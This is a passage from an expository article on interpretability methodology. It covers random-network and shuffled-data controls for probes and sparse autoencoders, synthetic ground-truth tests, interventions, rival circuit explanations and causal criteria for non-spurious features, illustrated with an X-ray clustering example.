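The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes for whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. The word vectors that enter the network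 already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was much larger than chance would explain.

BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. The words of a review reveal its tone, and a random network preserves much of that information. A probe that does better than guessing may therefore be using information already in the input rather than anything the model has computed.

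Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on text that activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other text were the ones that activated the feature.

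The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for the smallest ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in another control, which replaced the vector for each word with fresh random numbers every time the word occurred. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they still give a word a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn to detect individual words. For example, one feature from a random network fired on the word "tasks" in a text about cryptocurrency and in another about mitochondria, which makes it easy to explain even though it reveals nothing that the network has learned.

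A little algebra shows how the structure can survive. If an input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz + noise, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The sparse code z stays the same, and only the dictionary changes, from D to WD. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, the output of a random network still had a sparse structure, sometimes stronger than the input's. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve this structure or create it.

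In the trained networks, a feature's activity spread over more words in deeper layers, and some features responded to many words but still had accurate explanations. Most features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average explanation score can't show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing.

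Two earlier studies found clearer differences. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that explanation scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. The first result fits the finding that the gap is wider in small models. To explain the second, Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and line up with particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

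### Random parts in the method itself

Another control randomises part of the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. One version fixed the decoder's vectors at random directions and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder's vectors, which largely determine what text activates each feature. The table compares these versions with ordinary SAEs. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

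| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging, because random directions did as well as learned ones. An SAE for this model has 73,728 features, so the best match for each concept will often be good by chance. Training gave a clear advantage in the other two columns.

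Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They rely mostly on a third version, in which each decoder vector could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance, its explanations scored 0.88 against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and its editing score reached 0.78. But SAEs restricted in this way can still learn a great deal about the model's features. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The results therefore show that good scores don't require accurate directions, but they don't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

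The opposite kind of control tests a method on data for which the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Real activations may be easier or harder than these artificial ones, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well while finding almost none of the features.

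### What should we shuffle?

A control is informative only if it removes the structure in question and keeps the rest. Patil and colleagues compared the activity of each feature in their physics SAEs with physical quantities such as the steepness of a wave. As a control, they shuffled the positions of each quantity's values 500 times and recorded the best match among the 512 features each time, which correctly accounts for having searched many features. The real matches were more than ten standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

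This is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffling the positions also destroys the smoothness of the physical quantity. With 4,000 positions, the best of 512 features should have a correlation of only about 0.05 with a shuffled quantity, whereas two unrelated smooth patterns can easily have a much higher correlation. Sliding the whole pattern sideways instead would keep the smoothness and test the match more fairly.

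The X-ray researcher faces the same choice. Shuffling every pixel separately across the scans would turn them into noise, and almost any real collection of images would look structured by comparison. A better control is an artificial cloud of points with the same averages and correlations as the scans but no separate groups. Splitting such a cloud in two leaves 36% of the squared distance along its main direction within the halves. Under both hypotheses the scans form two distinct groups, so their figure should be lower. If it is also about 36%, the researcher has no evidence of groups.

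If the researcher used a neural network to turn the scans into vectors before clustering them, an untrained network provides a second control. If the groups reflect the hospital, the untrained network's vectors will probably produce much the same groups, since differences in brightness easily survive random layers. This is less likely if the groups reflect disease, but still possible because large cloudy patches also change the brightness. Getting much the same groups would therefore suggest, but not prove, that they reflect the hospital.

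### A third hospital

A chance pattern disappears in new data from any source, but an artefact of data collection disappears only if the new data come from somewhere that doesn't share it. Suppose the researcher obtains 1,000 scans from a third hospital, West, half of them showing pneumonia, and assigns each to the nearer of the two existing groups. If the groups reflect disease, about 400 of the 500 scans with pneumonia and 100 of the 500 others should fall into the first group. If the groups reflect the hospital, the result depends on West's equipment. If it resembles North's, nearly all 1,000 scans will fall into the first group.

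Measuring accuracy separately on each collection can reveal errors that overall accuracy hides. The COVID-19 classifier, for example, had high overall accuracy but made many errors on one of its two collections. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) describes methods that build such a check into training. They use datasets from several environments and require the relationship between the representation and the label to be the same in all of them.

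However, data from a new source can contain the same artefact. All three hospitals might X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that produces distinctive images. The groups could then reflect which machine was used and still predict the disease at West. A sound representation could also fail at West. If West treats children, their pneumonia may look different from the adult pneumonia that the representation tracks well.

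New sources do little against method artefacts such as PCA's phantom waves, which would turn up in another laboratory's smooth recordings too.

### Changing a feature and watching the result

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers remove or change part of the activations and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

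Patil and colleagues subtracted a feature's contribution from a network's last hidden layer and measured where the predicted solution changed. The output is a linear function of that layer, so removing almost any feature will change something, and we need to compare the effect with that of removing random features of a similar kind. When they made this comparison, removing the features that best matched a physical quantity usually had more localised effects.

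Even an explanation that passes every intervention may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network learned XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that produce the right outputs without the rest of the network, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted all its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

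The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input and replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from a different input. If the neurons carry out the step, this should change the output exactly as the same replacement in the algorithm would. The researchers tested only two algorithms, but both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

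Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, so the totals overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. But the two algorithms do describe different computations, and the test gave no basis for choosing between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons, have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can list all the circuits of a large model to check. In a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, however, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid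 circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how a richer set of interventions can help distinguish explanations that fit the same behaviour. Suppose a network copies its input X into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit with only A reproduces this behaviour, as does one with only B or one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But if we set A to 0 in the full network, the output still equals X, whereas the circuit with only A predicts 0. If we set A to 1, the output is always 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the output correctly in both tests.

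The X-ray researcher can intervene by editing the scans. If the groups reflect the hospitals, giving a North scan the brightness and borders of a South scan should move it to the other group, while adding or removing cloudy patches should not. If the groups reflect disease, the reverse should hold. But brightness, borders or a text label may each be enough alone to place a scan in its hospital's group. Changing only the borders would then have no effect, just as setting A to 0 has none, and the researcher might wrongly rule out the hospital. Changing all the signs of the hospital together avoids this mistake, if the researcher knows what they are.

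### Labels and a causal definition

Information from outside the scans can settle the question more directly. For example, a researcher might learn which hospital 50 of the scans came from. If the groups reflect the hospital, they will match it for all 50 scans. If they reflect the disease, they should match the hospital for only about 68%, because 680 of North's scans and 320 of South's have cloudy patches, and the chance of all 50 matching would be less than one in 100 million. This test is easy and decisive, but it works only for an artefact that someone thought to record.

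Knowing the diagnosis doesn't help by itself, since 80% of the first group have pneumonia under both hypotheses. Wang and Jordan give a definition that distinguishes them. They call a representation non-spurious to the extent that its feature is a sufficient cause of the label. If Z is the representation and Y is the label, they measure this by the probability of sufficiency,

P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y).

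Here Y(Z = z) is the label an image would receive if we changed it so that its representation became z. We therefore start with images that have neither the feature nor the label, add the feature, and ask how often the label appears. Wang and Jordan give the example of a classifier for pictures of dogs. Adding a dog's face to a picture makes people label it "dog", but adding grass doesn't, however often dogs and grass appear together.

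They define efficiency in a similar way, as the probability that removing the feature removes the label. The probability that a feature is both sufficient and necessary is at least

P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)),

where "do" means that we set the feature ourselves instead of selecting images that already have it.

In the X-ray example, the share of scans with pneumonia differs by 60 percentage points between the two groups, whichever hypothesis is true. If we could give all 2,000 scans North's brightness and borders, or give them all South's, radiologists would still see pneumonia in half of them, so the causal difference is zero under the hospital hypothesis. Under the disease hypothesis, it could be as large as 60 points if the radiologists base their readings on the cloudy patches.

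Researchers can use this definition without editing the images. Wang and Jordan derive conditions under which ordinary labelled data are enough to estimate the bound, and report that an algorithm based on it found non-spurious features more often than standard methods did. But the data must contain the necessary contrasts. If every patient at North had pneumonia and nobody at South did, no number of labelled scans from these two hospitals could separate the two causes.

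The approach also assumes that people chose the labels from the image alone. That is reasonable for pictures of dogs, but a diagnosis in a hospital record may reflect a blood test or the doctor's knowledge that most patients on the ward have pneumonia. Whether a feature counts as necessary also depends on which images are in the collection. If most of the dog pictures without a visible face show dogs looking away, people will still label them "dog", and a face will not count as necessary.

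Wang and Jordan offer a different test for data without labels, which checks whether a representation separates its features properly. If two features can vary independently, the possible values of one should not depend on the value of the other, so a plot of one against the other should fill a rectangle. The test detects a 45-degree rotation of two uniform variables, because the rotation turns their square plot into a diamond. It would not detect the four-step construction of Locatello and colleagues, whose entangled outputs fill the square as evenly as the original variables. Wang and Jordan's guarantee that the right features are identifiable therefore needs further conditions.

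### Reporting the rivals

If these checks don't narrow the candidates to one, the researcher can report the whole Rashomon set of near-best models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends reporting all explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

To look for rivals, the X-ray researcher could search for a second grouping that scores nearly as well as the first but differs from it as much as possible. Running the same method with many seeds might never find one, since every run may reach the same solution. If the hospital and the disease shape the images about equally, the search will find both groupings. Comparing them divides the scans into four sets: 680 from North with cloudy patches, 320 from North without, 320 from South with and 680 from South without. These sets show that the first grouping captured only one of the two differences.

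We can't tell from a set of good models which one tracks the disease, and the set may not include one that does. If the hospital hypothesis is right, the equipment may affect so many pixels that every grouping close to the best score follows the hospital. If the disease hypothesis is right, the set may contain only groupings that follow the patches. Either report would show a single clear winner, so someone who doesn't know what the groups mean couldn't tell the two apart. A tolerance that is too small can exclude a useful rival, and one that is too large can admit too many models to examine.

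When the set has tens of thousands of members, as in the XOR network, listing them is of little use to a reader. A researcher can still report what all the members have in common, and those conclusions don't depend on which member is chosen. For the X-rays, every grouping in the set might put two scans together if they come from the same hospital and both have clear lungs.

Some researchers would rather choose the simplest explanation. That is reasonable when one explanation is much simpler than the others, but the example with A and B shows that two can be equally simple. Others doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict what a network will do can likewise use either of two equally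 accurate explanations. The choice between the X-ray groupings does matter, because a doctor who treats patients according to the hospital grouping will treat many of the wrong people.

The table shows how each check fares against the three kinds of spurious representation.

| Check | Chance pattern | Dataset artefact | Method artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Misses it, because the sample is the same | Misses it | Catches it only if it depends on random choices |
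| Shuffled data or untrained networks | Catches it if the control repeats the whole search | Usually misses it, though an untrained network may give a warning | Catches it if the control keeps the structure that causes it |
| Data from another source | Catches it | Catches it unless the new source shares it | Usually misses it |
| Interventions | Misses it if the network has learned to use it | Catches it if someone knows what to change | Catches it if the network doesn't use the feature |
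| Side information | Catches it if the information covers new records | Catches it if someone recorded the artefact, or if the labels vary separately from it | Catches it if the method's groups should match known facts and don't |
| Reporting all good models | May reveal rivals that fit as well | Reveals a better grouping only if it scores nearly as well | Reveals an arbitrary split by finding many others |
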